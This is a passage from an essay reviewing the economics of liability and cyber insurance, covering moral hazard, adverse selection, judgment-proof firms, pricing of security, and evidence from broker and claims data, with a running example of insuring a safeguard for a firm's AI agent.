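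But Holmstrom's proof assumes the signal costs nothing to obtain and use, and he points out that the result does not tell us how much a signal is worth. In the safeguard example, full cover costs the deployer $500,000 when the insurer cannot observe the safeguard, while the same cover plus the safeguard costs $300,000 when it can. An inspection is therefore worth at most $200,000 a year, so one that cost $250,000 would not be worth having even if it were perfectly accurate.

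Insurers can also raise the price after a claim. Parra and Winter explain that in the standard model this does not encourage care if care is the only thing hidden from the insurer. Next year's risk depends on next year's care, so an old claim gives the insurer no reason to charge more. The insurer may also be unsure how risky the firm is, which is the problem that caused the trouble in Akerlof's market. In that case a claim is evidence of a riskier firm, and the prospect of a higher premium makes the firm more careful.

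In the safeguard example, premium increases after a claim would have to cost the deployer $3.33 million to justify spending $100,000 on the safeguard now. That is more than six times the $500,000 premium. A deployer facing such an increase would probably look for another insurer or stop buying cover.

Negligence law may also encourage insured firms to take care. Under a negligence rule, a firm is liable only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law required the safeguard, a firm could avoid liability by spending $100,000 on it, and Shavell argues that nobody would pay $500,000 for insurance in order to be negligent. He says firms still buy liability cover because courts make mistakes and employees slip up. His argument assumes that courts have settled what adequate care is, which seems optimistic for AI agents.

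### A firm with only $1 million to lose

Many people once considered liability insurance immoral because it seemed to remove the punishment for carelessness, and the Soviet Union banned it. Shavell argues that a ban is a mistake even when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are. It would deprive buyers of protection they want without helping victims, who receive full compensation either way. But this argument assumes that whoever causes the harm can pay for it.

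Suppose the deployer has no insurance and only $1 million in assets, so it can lose no more than $1 million, whatever it owes. The safeguard saves it 3 per cent of that, or $30,000, so it does not spend the $100,000. The other $270,000 of the expected saving would have gone to the people it might harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed such "judgment proof" firms and individuals, who cannot fully pay what a court decides they owe.

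If this firm buys $10 million of cover from an insurer that verifies safeguards, the fair premium is $500,000 without the safeguard and $200,000 with it. The firm therefore spends $100,000 on the safeguard to save $300,000 in premium. Insurance has made the firm safer because the insurer has $10 million at stake, while the firm had only $1 million at stake when uninsured.

The firm would not choose to buy the policy and the safeguard, though, because together they cost it $300,000 a year, and uninsured it expects to lose only $50,000. A law, a client or a lender would have to make it buy cover. Some owners go further and arrange to have little to lose. Parra and Winter describe a New York taxi business that put its cabs into separate companies and deliberately gave them few assets.

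*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. At a flat premium, compulsory cover does not change the $1 million firm's decision about the safeguard, although victims now get paid. Without insurance, a firm with $4 million in assets would buy the safeguard because it saves the firm $120,000, but the firm stops buying it once a flat-premium policy covers the whole loss.

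The alternative is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. In this example, $3.33 million would be enough to make the safeguard worthwhile. But Shavell points out that asset requirements may keep some firms out of activities that are worth doing, and a small firm with a useful AI product could easily be one of them.

### When insurance makes firms safer on balance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) builds a general framework around this contrast. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and so has a stake in the answer, but it did not fund the article. The funding came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

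In Trout's account, cover gives the insured firm less reason to take care, especially when limits are high, while the insurer's inspections, discounts, conditions and refusals to insure give it more. Insurance has what he calls a net regulatory effect if the insurer's efforts increase care by more than cover reduces it. Otherwise, insurance does more harm than good to safety.

His main point is that insurance can improve safety only where a firm's incentive to take care is already too weak. A solvent deployer buys the safeguard even without insurance, so an insurer can at best preserve that incentive. Insurance could improve safety at the $1 million firm, which lacks it.

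Trout lists other problems besides thin assets, including competitive pressure, the hope of a government bailout and overconfidence. Suppose that a wealthy deployer's overconfident managers put the chance of a loss at 1 per cent and believe the safeguard would cut it to 0.4 per cent. They skip it because it costs more than the $60,000 they expect it to save. An insurer with a better estimate could offer a discount large enough to change their minds. But these managers would also think a $200,000 premium was far too high, so they might never buy the policy.

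Trout also cites a caveat from the economist Randolph Beard. When a firm with few assets spends money on safety, some of that money would otherwise have gone to its victims, so safety costs the firm less than it appears to. The effect is small in the example, where paying for the safeguard leaves the firm only $900,000 to lose and so raises its saving from $30,000 to $32,000. It matters more when accidents are frequent.

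Under the framework, insurance can do less good or harm when the victims are the firm's own customers, because customers can punish an unsafe product by going elsewhere. Many of the travel company's likely losses are of this kind, such as when its agent wrongly promises refunds or deletes bookings. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders. He applies the framework to companies that build frontier models rather than to deployers, and he thinks that even for those companies, insurance would help only under a carefully designed mandate.

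Some evidence supports parts of this. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found firms took more risk when they could not pay for the damage, with some improvement when the law required them to insure. He also describes car insurers that jointly fund a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But he does not try to measure either of his two forces, so his framework is a sensible guide to where insurance might make AI safer, but only weak evidence that it does.

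### What models of cyber insurance add

Cyber insurance has its own theoretical literature, partly because hackers respond to defences and companies share networks. The models in it show which assumptions lead to more or less safety, but claims and security data are needed to establish what insured companies actually did.

*Effective Premium Discrimination for Designing Cyber Insurance Policies with Rare Losses* (Khalili, Zhang and Liu, 2019) compares two ways to charge careful firms less. The insurer can assess the firm's security before setting the premium, or it can raise the second year's premium after a claim in the first. The model has a single firm that dislikes risk and a profit-seeking insurer that is indifferent to it. The policy covers every loss in full, so the firm makes no effort unless it is rewarded for care.

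Pricing on past claims and assessing the firm beforehand can both work when losses are reasonably common. Khalili and colleagues also model losses that become ever rarer and larger while the expected loss stays finite, and they assume that the firm thinks these losses are rarer than the insurer does. In this case, pricing on past claims leads the firm to make no safety effort. Assessing it beforehand still works if the assessment is accurate enough and the expected loss is large enough relative to the cost of care.

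The safeguard example helps explain the failure. If the possible loss were $100 million and the safeguard cut its chance from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent, the expected saving would still be $300,000. But the premium increase after a claim would have to reach about $33 million to justify the safeguard's $100,000 cost. Khalili and colleagues also consider a firm that relaxes after passing the assessment, and propose a second assessment during the policy year, with a penalty if the score has dropped.

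In the July 2026 model by Hu and colleagues, one insurer covers a network of firms but cannot observe their risk or effort. Each firm's security also protects its neighbours. Effort makes losses smaller and less variable. More generous cover reduces effort. Better security at neighbouring firms also reduces it, because each firm can rely on the others.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that premium discounts encourage effort, but their result is poor support for discounts that reward a safeguard directly. In their model, the discount depends on what the insurer sees before the sale, such as past claims or audits, and not on what the firm does afterwards. A firm indifferent to risk would therefore not change its effort. A risk-averse firm does more only because the discount leaves it richer, and the model's formula for risk aversion, contrary to the usual assumption in economics, makes richer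 firms more averse to a given loss.

Insurance can reduce security even when nobody has hidden information. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams, 2017) describes a model in which everyone is fully informed, companies dislike risk, and attackers join in whenever hacking looks profitable. If companies defend themselves better, some attackers give up, which protects everyone else too, but no company counts that benefit when it decides what to spend.

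In Massacci and colleagues' model, insurance lowers total security spending and attracts more attackers, even at fair prices. A plausible reason is that uninsured firms spend extra because they fear a ruinous loss, and cover removes that fear. A monopoly insurer can gain by requiring too little security, because a bigger threat lets it charge more. The mechanism might apply to people who plant malicious instructions for AI agents to find, but it doesn't apply to an agent that deletes a database by mistake.

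Most of these models stop when the loss occurs. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* adds what a firm does next, such as hiring investigators, restoring systems and warning customers. In its basic version, the firm is indifferent to risk, and the price of insurance does not depend on prevention. The policy pays a share of the firm's response costs but covers only some kinds of loss. Because response costs the firm less and it still bears much of the damage, it spends more on response, and it also spends less on prevention.

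In a numerical example based loosely on the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, insurance cuts prevention spending from $17.4 million to $6.5 million and raises expected response spending from $8.2 million to $30.5 million. The expected remaining loss falls slightly, from $1.75 million to $1.71 million, and the firm ends up about $10.8 million richer.

The paper presents this sort of outcome as a win for the firm, its customers and the insurer. But on these figures the insurer collects a $150,000 premium and expects to pay out about $22 million. The total cost of prevention, response and remaining losses rises from $27.4 million to $38.7 million. The firm gains because the insurer pays for most of its response and charges far too little for doing so. The paper says the numbers are only illustrative, and the incentive to respond more vigorously does not depend on them, but the example is no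 evidence that such a policy could survive in a market.

An extension is more persuasive. In it, the firm dislikes risk, and the insurer sees the firm's prevention before setting a fair price. Prevention falls in only 46 per cent of the tested combinations of policy terms and other assumptions. In the nine combinations reported in detail, prevention always rises and expected losses fall. The firm is better off than without insurance in only three of the nine, and in all three the insurer pays half of the covered costs rather than 75 or 90 per cent.

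## How did cyber insurers price security they could not see?

Insurers have sold cyber insurance since the late 1990s, to customers whose security they could seldom inspect and against attackers who kept changing their methods. As the market grew, most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*. Many people had expected insurers to reward careful customers. Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, cite a 2001 essay in which the security expert Bruce Schneier imagined every organisation buying cover and getting a discount for replacing insecure software. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the market grow, because it believed insurers would push companies towards better security.

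### Narrow policies, then a separate market

The first cyber policies filled gaps in other kinds of insurance. A shop that opened a website became a publisher and could face claims its general liability policy did not cover, so insurers such as Chubb adapted the policies they sold to media companies. Other insurers extended professional liability cover for software firms, and AIG covered liability for stolen credit card numbers. At Lloyd's of London, underwriters who insured against kidnapping added cover for extortion by hackers.

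Insurers later combined these into a single product. Demand grew after 2002, when California passed the first US law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. People who learned that a company had lost their data could sue it. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study in which breached firms spent an average of $1.07 million each on lawyers and $170,000 on notifying people.

Removing cyber losses from general policies took longer. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed more than $1 billion under its property insurance, and the food company Mondelez claimed more than $100 million. One insurer refused to pay for NotPetya damage, arguing that the attack was a "hostile or war-like action". Insurers responded to such disputes by writing clearer exclusions into general policies and selling cyber cover separately. The American Academy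 of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) puts US cyber premiums at $4.6 billion in 2021, more than double the 2019 figure, with about 63 per cent from stand-alone policies.

Some early insurers would not sell cover without a security assessment. Annual market surveys by the consultant Richard Betterley show that the number of insurers with this rule rose at first and then dropped quickly between 2001 and 2004. Customers disliked long, intrusive assessments, and insurers could not show that they reduced claims enough to justify the expense. Insurers relied instead on low limits, which capped their losses from a badly secured customer, and one-year policies, which let them change the price every year.

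### What the forms asked and how the formulas worked

Many insurers in the United States have to file their policy wording, application forms and price formulas with state regulators. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, collected 235 of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. Few were complete, but together they contained 34 different questionnaires and 69 rate schedules, which set out how to calculate a premium. Insurers do not have to file prices in one part of the market, so the study may be less informative about the largest customers.

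Together, the questionnaires covered 118 topics. Of these, 51 concerned policies and procedures, 35 the organisation and its data, 21 technical matters and 11 legal compliance. The median form had 26 questions and the longest had almost 70. Nearly all asked about past incidents, and many asked in detail about how the company handled payment cards. Few asked how the company's computer systems were built, and only one asked how much the company spent on security. Forms that asked about a security policy usually asked whether the company had one but not what it required.

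| How the insurer set the price | Rate schedules |
|---|---|
| One price for every customer | 15 |
| One price for each broad hazard group | 4 |
| Size, industry, limit and similar factors | 11 |
| The same factors, plus answers to security questions | 39 |

Of the 69 schedules, 30 (43 per cent) took no account of security practices. The simplest were for small businesses. In one example from Romanosky and colleagues, the insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20 per cent and the average cost at $49,800, an expected loss of $99.60. Adding a margin equal to 35 per cent of the premium gave a price of $153 for everybody.

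The more elaborate schedules started from a base rate and multiplied it by a series of factors:

premium = base rate × limit factor × retention factor × industry factor × security factors × claims-history factor

Here is how that might work for a healthcare company with $200 million in assets that wants a $5 million limit. The figures all come from the filings but may be from different insurers. I set the retention and claims-history factors to 1.

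- The base rate for assets between $100 million and $250 million is $7,000.
- The factor for a $5 million limit is 2.987, which brings the price to $20,909.
- The factor for healthcare is 1.20, which brings it to $25,091.
- If the company has a written security policy and reviews it every year, the underwriter multiplies by 0.80 to 0.90. If it does neither, the underwriter multiplies by 1.10 to 1.20. The final price can therefore be anything from $20,073 to $30,109.

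The schedule appears to give security a fair amount of weight. A company that gives the worst answer pays 50% more than one that gives the best, and other security factors also multiply the premium. But the $10,000 difference depends on whether the company has a document and rereads it, which is easy to arrange and may have little to do with how well it keeps attackers out. Size affects the price far more, with the largest companies in the same base-rate table paying nine times as much as the smallest.

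The base rates were often guesses. In 56 of the filings, insurers explained to the regulator where their numbers came from. Some used published surveys of computer crime, some relied on their underwriters' judgement, and some copied competitors. One said that "we have not experienced any claims over the past three years". Another borrowed ten years of loss trends from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage pension and benefit plans.

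Woods, Moore and Simpson, in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, tried to infer cyber losses from the prices of 26 insurers. This is a clever use of scarce data, but averaging many estimates works best when they are made independently, and some of these insurers had clearly seen others' prices.

### Why an honest answer can mislead

Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company can truthfully say it encrypts its data and still do it badly. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. A company can truthfully say it uses this even if it forgot to switch it on for a few old accounts, but an attacker needs only one of those accounts. The hackers who shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 got in with a password for an account that its owner no longer used. A general question about login rules would probably not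 have revealed that account.

Some applicants give false answers, and an insurer can refuse to pay when it finds out. Columbia Casualty refused to pay Cottage Health System, which had left factory settings in place and was running systems without security patches, despite what it had written in its application. Shavell described this kind of check after a loss. But Woods and Moore report that the case was the first of its kind, and that many people thought Cottage should have negotiated the security condition out of its contract. They found few policies with such conditions. An insurer known for disputing claims over missed patches may struggle to find customers.

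Insurers also had trouble knowing what to ask. *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods, 2019) notes that in most industries fewer than 0.3 per cent of firms had a recorded incident in a given year. Even if a security product halved the number of attacks, a trial would need more than 8,600 organisations to show that it worked. *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance* (Romanosky, 2022) concludes that insurers do not know which controls reduce risk most. Insurers therefore faced information scarcity as well as information asymmetry, and one that could see every setting on a customer's network would still have had difficulty pricing the risk.

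### Why insurers that asked more lost business

Companies usually buy cyber insurance through a broker, who typically earns a percentage of the premium. Woods and Moore, who interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's market, describe a "race to the bottom" in which brokers steered applicants to the insurers with the least demanding procedures. For larger clients, brokers often replaced the application form with a meeting or phone call, and some questions went unanswered. One underwriter said a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on.

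In principle, careful companies should have chosen insurers whose inspections could earn them a lower price, but the cost of inspection makes this difficult. Suppose a company would pay $20,000 for a policy with no inspection, and a proper inspection costs $15,000. The inspection has to cut the premium by three-quarters before the company gains anything, whether the company or the insurer pays for it. The broker would also do more work for a smaller commission.

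Insurers might have avoided this problem by agreeing on a minimum security standard. The payment card companies set one for shops that handle card data, and they can cut off a shop that fails to comply. Woods and Moore think a similar agreement between insurers would probably break competition law. They also doubt that the card standard worked very well, because investigators of nearly every major card theft found that the victim had not been complying.

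Nine interviews are a small sample, but evidence from other countries is similar. Nieuwesteeg and colleagues asked nine insurers in the Netherlands for policies for six small and medium-sized firms, and found that the insurers made very few demands about security. In Swedish interviews, insurers said good security earned a discount, but many did not offer one in practice.

Many of the Lloyd's underwriters wanted cover to become scarcer so that they could ask harder questions without losing the customer, and cover soon did become scarcer.

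### The ransomware losses

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to restore them. Early demands were often a few hundred dollars. From about 2016, criminal programmers began renting their software to other criminals, and gangs learned to study a victim's finances before setting the ransom. Some looked for the victim's insurance certificate. From 2019 they also stole data and threatened to publish it, which gave even companies with good backups a reason to pay. The ransom could be a small part of the loss. A public utility in Lansing, Michigan, paid $25,000 in 2016 and then spent $2.4 million on its response and recovery.

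Insurers had based their prices mainly on data breaches, and the jump in claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. The credit-rating agency Fitch put the 2020 loss ratio on stand-alone US cyber policies, including legal defence costs, at 73 per cent, up from an average of 42 per cent over the previous five years. At 73 per cent, an insurer like the invented one that covered 1,000 companies, which spends $4,000 on expenses for every $10,000 of claims, would lose money.

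GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2021), a report from the US Congress's audit office, records how insurers first responded. In late 2020, more than half of the brokers surveyed said their clients' prices had risen by 10 to 30 per cent, and insurers were cutting coverage limits. Marsh, a large broker, reported that US prices in the last quarter of 2021 were on average 130 per cent higher than a year earlier.

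Now that cover was scarce, insurers could demand better security. They began to refuse companies that lacked multi-factor authentication, and pressed customers to keep backups that attackers could not reach. Woods and Moore had suggested that ransomware might force insurers to influence security as they never had before, and to some extent it did. But these were conditions for getting cover, so a company that met them had little reason to do more. Many could comply by switching on a feature in software they already owned. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers still struggled to check whether customers had set up the controls properly and kept them running.

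By 2022 the loss ratio was back below 50 per cent. Higher prices alone could have caused this fall, even if the new controls had no effect. If premiums double and claims stay the same, a ratio of 73 per cent falls to 36.5 per cent. Companies also had their own reasons to improve their security, since no policy pays for all the disruption that ransomware causes.

### Scans, discounts and pooled data

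An insurer can learn about a company's security without asking it anything by running an external scan, which checks the machines the company exposes to the internet for problems such as outdated software or an unprotected remote login. Some vendors turn the results into a single score, like a credit rating. Scans are cheap and take up none of the customer's time, so an insurer that uses them doesn't have to lose business to a rival that checks less. Newer insurers such as Coalition and At-Bay also scan during the policy year and warn customers about what they find, which is close to the second assessment that Khalili and colleagues proposed.

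A scan cannot show whether backups work, how many employees have administrator rights, or whether anybody reads the alerts. Woods and Moore worry that companies will improve their scores and neglect security that nobody can see from outside.

Better information does not always lead to useful discounts either. The Lloyd's underwriters adjusted prices for their overall impression of a company and could not say what any single control was worth. One remarked that "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs", meaning records of network activity. Woods and Moore suggest that discounts for controls a company already has do not encourage companies to adopt them, just as cheap cinema tickets for students do not persuade anyone to go to university.

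The premium also limits the size of any discount. Romanosky and colleagues report average premiums of $10,000 to $25,000, so even free insurance would not have covered the cost of the $100,000 safeguard in the moral hazard example. An insurer could still require expensive safeguards, but discounts would not pay for them.

Pooling claims data might at least show which controls work. Woods and Moore found most insurers willing to share data, but the few that objected tended to hold most of it. In 2021 seven insurers, including AIG, Beazley, Chubb and Travelers, founded CyberAcuView to pool data on cyber losses. Because incidents are rare, pooling would give insurers more to learn from, but only if the records show which controls each policyholder had in place, including those that never claimed. Romanosky has recommended linking application forms to claims for this purpose. But according to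 Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers may avoid recording the details of an incident in case people suing the policyholder obtain them.

Prices began to fall in 2023 and, by Marsh's figures, were still falling in late 2025. Insurers seem to have kept the new security requirements, though some people in the industry had expected them to disappear once cover became plentiful again. In 2026 the trade publication CIO Dive reported that insurers were scrutinising both applications and claims more closely. It also described uncertainty about how insurers would apply war exclusions to attacks by groups linked to Iran.

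### What blunt pricing cost

Cyber insurers charged customers by size and industry, kept coverage limits low, and raised prices for nearly everyone when claims rose. Most insurers made money this way in most years, although they never measured their customers' security well.

Careful companies paid more than their risk justified, because they got little discount for being safer than others of the same size. The public also missed out on some of the security improvements it had hoped for. Insurers put more effort into helping companies respond after an attack, and Woods and Moore call these services the success story of cyber insurance. An insurer can send in lawyers and technicians within hours and see the savings on a claim, whereas it never sees the attacks that better security prevented. But helping victims pay ransoms quickly also made ransomware more profitable, which probably led to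 more attacks on everyone else.

Another problem was a lack of reliable information. CSIS observes that the market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers said about their security. Governments were also slow to collect data, partly because they expected insurers to do it. The United States did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, two decades after California's law on data breaches.

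Blunt pricing does not explain every gap in cover. FDD (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, says that insurance covers only a small fraction of losses from cyber incidents, but attributes this partly to low demand, since no federal law requires cover and few companies insist that their business partners have it. CISA's earlier *Cyber Insurance Market Assessment* cites an estimate that 75 per cent of companies with over $1 billion in revenue in sectors such as finance and healthcare bought some cyber insurance, against fewer than 5 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses.

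Romanosky also questions whether companies were spending too little on security. He puts the median cost of a data breach to the firm at only $200,000 and argues that a firm may reasonably have other priorities. That is a fair reason not to treat every breach as a failure of insurance. But a median is a poor guide to rare, very large losses, and this one excludes losses to the firm's customers and neighbours.

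## Did adverse selection and moral hazard show up in cyber insurance?

Cyber insurers charged careful and careless companies of the same size much the same price, and seldom checked what they did after buying cover. This could encourage both adverse selection and moral hazard, but we need data to know whether it did. Direct tests on cyber policies are scarce, though three studies come close. Two use brokers' private records, and the third relies on guesses from annual reports about which companies are insured.

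### Do buyers of more cover have more claims?

Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié developed the standard test in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (2000), using French car insurance. Adverse selection and moral hazard both imply that, among customers who look alike to the insurer, those with more cover should have more claims. The test uses two equations:

- cover = 1 if Xβ + ε > 0
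- claim = 1 if Xγ + η > 0

Here X is everything the insurer uses to set the price, and ε and η are what X leaves unexplained. If ε and η are positively correlated, customers who bought more cover than their profile predicts also tended to claim more than it predicts. Chiappori and Salanié found no such correlation among young French drivers.

Suppose 2,000 companies look identical to a cyber insurer. Half buy a $5 million limit and half buy $1 million. Over the next year, 30 companies in the first group and 15 in the second suffer a breach, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The first group may have had a 3 per cent risk all along and bought more cover because they knew it, which is adverse selection. Or both groups may have started at 1.5 per cent, and the first group cut their security budgets once they had the bigger policy, which is moral hazard. The insurer cannot tell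 which happened from this comparison alone.

A zero correlation is also hard to interpret because, as *Asymmetric Information in the Home Insurance Market* points out, advantageous selection can cancel the correlation or even reverse it. The result can also depend on how cover is measured. In Danish car insurance, Donnelly, Englund and Nielsen found a significant correlation when they measured cover relative to the premium, but not when they measured it in money (*Importance of the Choice of Test for Finding Evidence of Asymmetric Information*). Cohen and Siegelman (2009) conclude in their review, *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, that the correlation exists in some markets and pools of policies but not in others.

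Researchers need extra evidence to separate adverse selection from moral hazard. Measuring a company's security before it buys cover can show whether buyers were already riskier, and measuring it again afterwards can show whether it got worse. A price change unrelated to security, such as a new tax, also helps, because adverse selection predicts that the average buyer gets riskier when cover becomes more expensive.

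Breaches are rare, so studies need large samples to detect whether insurance raises the risk. If 1.5 per cent of uninsured companies have an incident each year, a researcher needs about 1,500 insured and 1,500 uninsured companies for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that insurance doubles the risk. Detecting an increase of one-tenth would take about 108,000 of each.

### Riskier companies were likelier to buy

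Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen ran the most informative test and describes it in a contribution to Pain and Romanosky's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2026). Ning combined US records from one of the largest insurance brokers with data on past incidents and an outside vendor's security scores. Among contracts sold between 2019 and 2022, companies with past incidents or worse security scores were more likely to buy cyber insurance.

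Insurers could have produced this pattern by choosing to sell to risky companies at higher premiums. To check, Ning used the broker's questionnaires from 2021 and 2022 to separate companies that intended to apply from those that ended up with a policy. Companies tended to apply after an incident or a fall in their score. Their own answers about their security significantly predicted whether they got cover, but their score and size did not.

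The scores also made no meaningful difference to premiums. Riskier companies sought cover, and insurers did not reject them for bad scores. Small companies with recent incidents even received higher limits. Insurers controlled their exposure mainly by capping cover, especially for large companies.

Ning's *Working papers* web page adds that the questionnaire answers were only weakly correlated with actual risk. It also reports a second test, which compares how markets changed after a tax reform that affected some markets more than others. The result also supports adverse selection, and this test is better than comparing buyers with non-buyers because companies did not choose the reform.

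This is decent evidence that adverse selection happened, but it comes from one researcher, and the buyer-level data come from one broker. Ning's account in Pain and Romanosky gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so we cannot tell whether buyers were 5 per cent riskier than non-buyers or twice as risky. The publisher, the Geneva Association, is an association of insurance company chief executives, but this finding does not make them look good.

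Much of the information was not really private, either, because insurers already asked about past incidents and could buy security scores. Ning suggests that only large insurers typically had access to the scores, and that vendors sometimes revise them after an incident, which makes them less useful for predicting the next one. Even so, part of the problem was that insurers did not base prices on facts they could get, and better pricing could have fixed that part without an audit.

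The broker Aon's figures for 2021, reported in *US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops* (2022), suggest that rising prices did not drive safe companies out. A market that is unravelling should lose customers when prices rise, but the number of stand-alone policies rose 35 per cent that year while income per policy rose 25 per cent. These figures could hide the departure of some safe companies, because insurers were moving some customers out of package policies and ransomware had frightened many companies into buying.

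### Did companies relax once they were insured?

Ning also looked for moral hazard and found no evidence that buying insurance worsened companies' security scores or raised their chance of an incident.

Marsh's *MythBusters*, a short paper written with the same university's insurance institute, reports a similar result for ransomware. It uses more than a decade of records on Marsh clients with under $1 billion in revenue. The researchers grouped companies whose risk had followed similar trends before any of them bought cover, then compared buyers with non-buyers, controlling for revenue, number of employees, industry, location and year. They found no statistically significant rise in ransomware attacks after purchase.

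Marsh concludes that buying cyber insurance "does not increase ransomware risk", which is a stronger claim than its result supports. The paper gives no sample size, and the study could easily have missed a modest increase. Marsh also sells these policies. It assumed that clients used only one broker, so some companies in its uninsured group may have bought cover elsewhere, which would hide part of any difference between the groups. The two studies may not be independent, since both involve St. Gallen and use a large broker's data.

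Both studies measure the net effect of cover and the security demands that came with it. That is what matters for security, but we can learn little from it about what would happen if insurers sold the same cover without those demands.

Oyima-Antseleve (2023), in *Ahead of the Breach*, concludes the opposite, that companies use cyber insurance as a substitute for investing in security. The study covers large and medium-sized listed US companies from October 2022 to October 2023 and uses security scores from the rating firm SecurityScorecard. Oyima-Antseleve counts a company as insured if its annual report says so, or if cybersecurity terms appear within ten words of "insurance". About 35 per cent of the observations count as insured.

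The evidence on spending is weak. Companies rarely publish their security budgets, so Oyima-Antseleve uses general overheads and research spending instead, and security is only a small part of either. The study's estimates also do not support its argument that uninsured companies with worse scores spent more while insured ones did not. Among low spenders, where the pattern is clearest, the increase in overheads that goes with a worse score is about 15 per cent smaller for insured companies than for uninsured ones, and the increase in research spending is about 11 per cent larger. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

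In a regression with 547 observations, insured companies had about 2.6 times the odds of a breach, after allowing for size, debt, industry and other characteristics. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.03 to 6.6, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Adverse selection could also explain the association, since companies that expect a breach have more reason to buy insurance and to mention it to shareholders. The security score did not predict breaches in this regression, which weakens the case that insured companies were breached more because they had relaxed their security.

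Oyima-Antseleve also finds that insured companies held less cash on average, but those with worse scores held more than those with better ones. A company that thought its policy would cover everything would have no reason to hold more cash because of a worse score.

Surveys suggest that insurance increases security spending, at least at first. Pain and Romanosky cite one by Sophos, in which 76 per cent of companies had invested more in order to apply for cover, and one by Delinea, in which 96 per cent had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both firms sell security products. The surveys cover what companies did to get insurance, so they don't measure moral hazard, which concerns how companies behave once they are insured.

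If moral hazard was small, a likelier reason than fear of having a claim denied is that companies still bear part of the cost of an incident. Average payouts to small and medium-sized companies in the United States, Canada and Britain were close to 70 per cent of that cost. The company pays the rest and bears any uncounted loss of reputation. Fear of having a claim denied is probably not the main reason. FDD argues that insurers have not used the claims process to enforce the security measures customers said they had, for fear of losing business or losing in court. Pain and Romanosky cite an analysis of 4,650 claims by the broker Willis, in which 92 per cent of reported potential losses fell within the cover.

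### How much security controls matter

Adverse selection and moral hazard can be large only if risk varies between companies or with what they do. Claims data suggest that it does. In an interview summarised in Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, Daniel Woods of the insurer Coalition says that about 1,500 of its 100,000 customers have an incident each year. Customers with a particular Cisco security device exposed to the internet were five times more likely to claim.

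Suppose a tenth of customers had such a device. Their yearly chance of a claim would be about 5.4 per cent, against 1.1 per cent for everyone else. An insurer that ignored the device and priced every policy for a 1.5 per cent chance of a claim would overcharge customers without the device by about 40 per cent, and charge those with it less than a third of their expected claims.

An insurer can find that device with an external scan. Other differences are harder to see, such as accounts left without multi-factor authentication, which Woods says protects an individual account more than 90 per cent of the time. Part of a control's apparent effect can also come from the kind of company that adopts it. Pain and Romanosky cite a study in which organisations that regularly tested their plans for responding to an attack had fewer breach claims, but those organisations probably do many other sensible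 things too.

Few insurers seem to have linked application forms to claims, although Romanosky told an industry conference that this would take only "basic statistics". Insurance Times reported that insurers kept the two in separate computer systems.

### Why some insurers lost much more than others

Adverse selection can also happen between insurers. If one insurer learns to spot badly secured companies and charges them more, they will tend to go to rivals that cannot spot them. In a worked example by the insurer At-Bay, the insurer that can tell risks apart makes a profit of 750 while its rival loses 440. At-Bay adds that adverse selection requires at least one insurer to use the new information in its underwriting and pricing, so a general rise in losses is not enough.

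Some insurers did much worse than others. Among large US cyber insurers, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 in 2020. Aon found that in 2021, loss ratios among insurers with at least $5 million in cyber premiums ranged from below zero to 669 per cent. A ratio can fall below zero when an insurer releases money it had set aside for old claims. The German regulator BaFin also reported wide variation between insurers.

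Selection could explain these gaps, if careless underwriters attracted the customers that others turned away, but so could pricing. If two insurers have identical customers and $6 million each in claims, but one charges $15 million in premiums and the other $8 million, their loss ratios will be 40 and 75 per cent.

Luck could also explain much of the difference between insurers' loss ratios. An insurer with $20 million in premiums would expect about 144 claims if its loss ratio and average claim matched the US market averages for 2021, which were 66 per cent and $91,833. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is five times the average, its loss ratio has a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points. In a large group of such insurers, the average loss ratios of the best and worst quarters of the group would differ by about 71 points, even if they all had equally risky customers and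 charged the same prices. If the standard deviation of claim sizes were only twice the average, the gap would be about 31 points. These figures are rough because they treat yearly results as normally distributed. The gap would be smaller for larger insurers.

The widening of the gap from 2019 to 2020 is even weaker evidence of selection. The rating agency AM Best put the overall loss ratio at 44.8 per cent in 2019 and 67.8 per cent in 2020, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Totally Reassess Approach to ‘Grim’ Cyber Insurance Market* (2021). The ratio rose at 15 of the 20 largest insurers, apparently because ransomware hit nearly everyone. If ransomware had raised every insurer's losses in the same proportion, the 53-point gap would have grown to about 80 points, which is more than the actual gap in 2020.

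Adverse selection would be a more convincing explanation if the same insurers did badly year after year, and if their customers already had worse security when they bought cover.

### Did insured companies in Germany do better?

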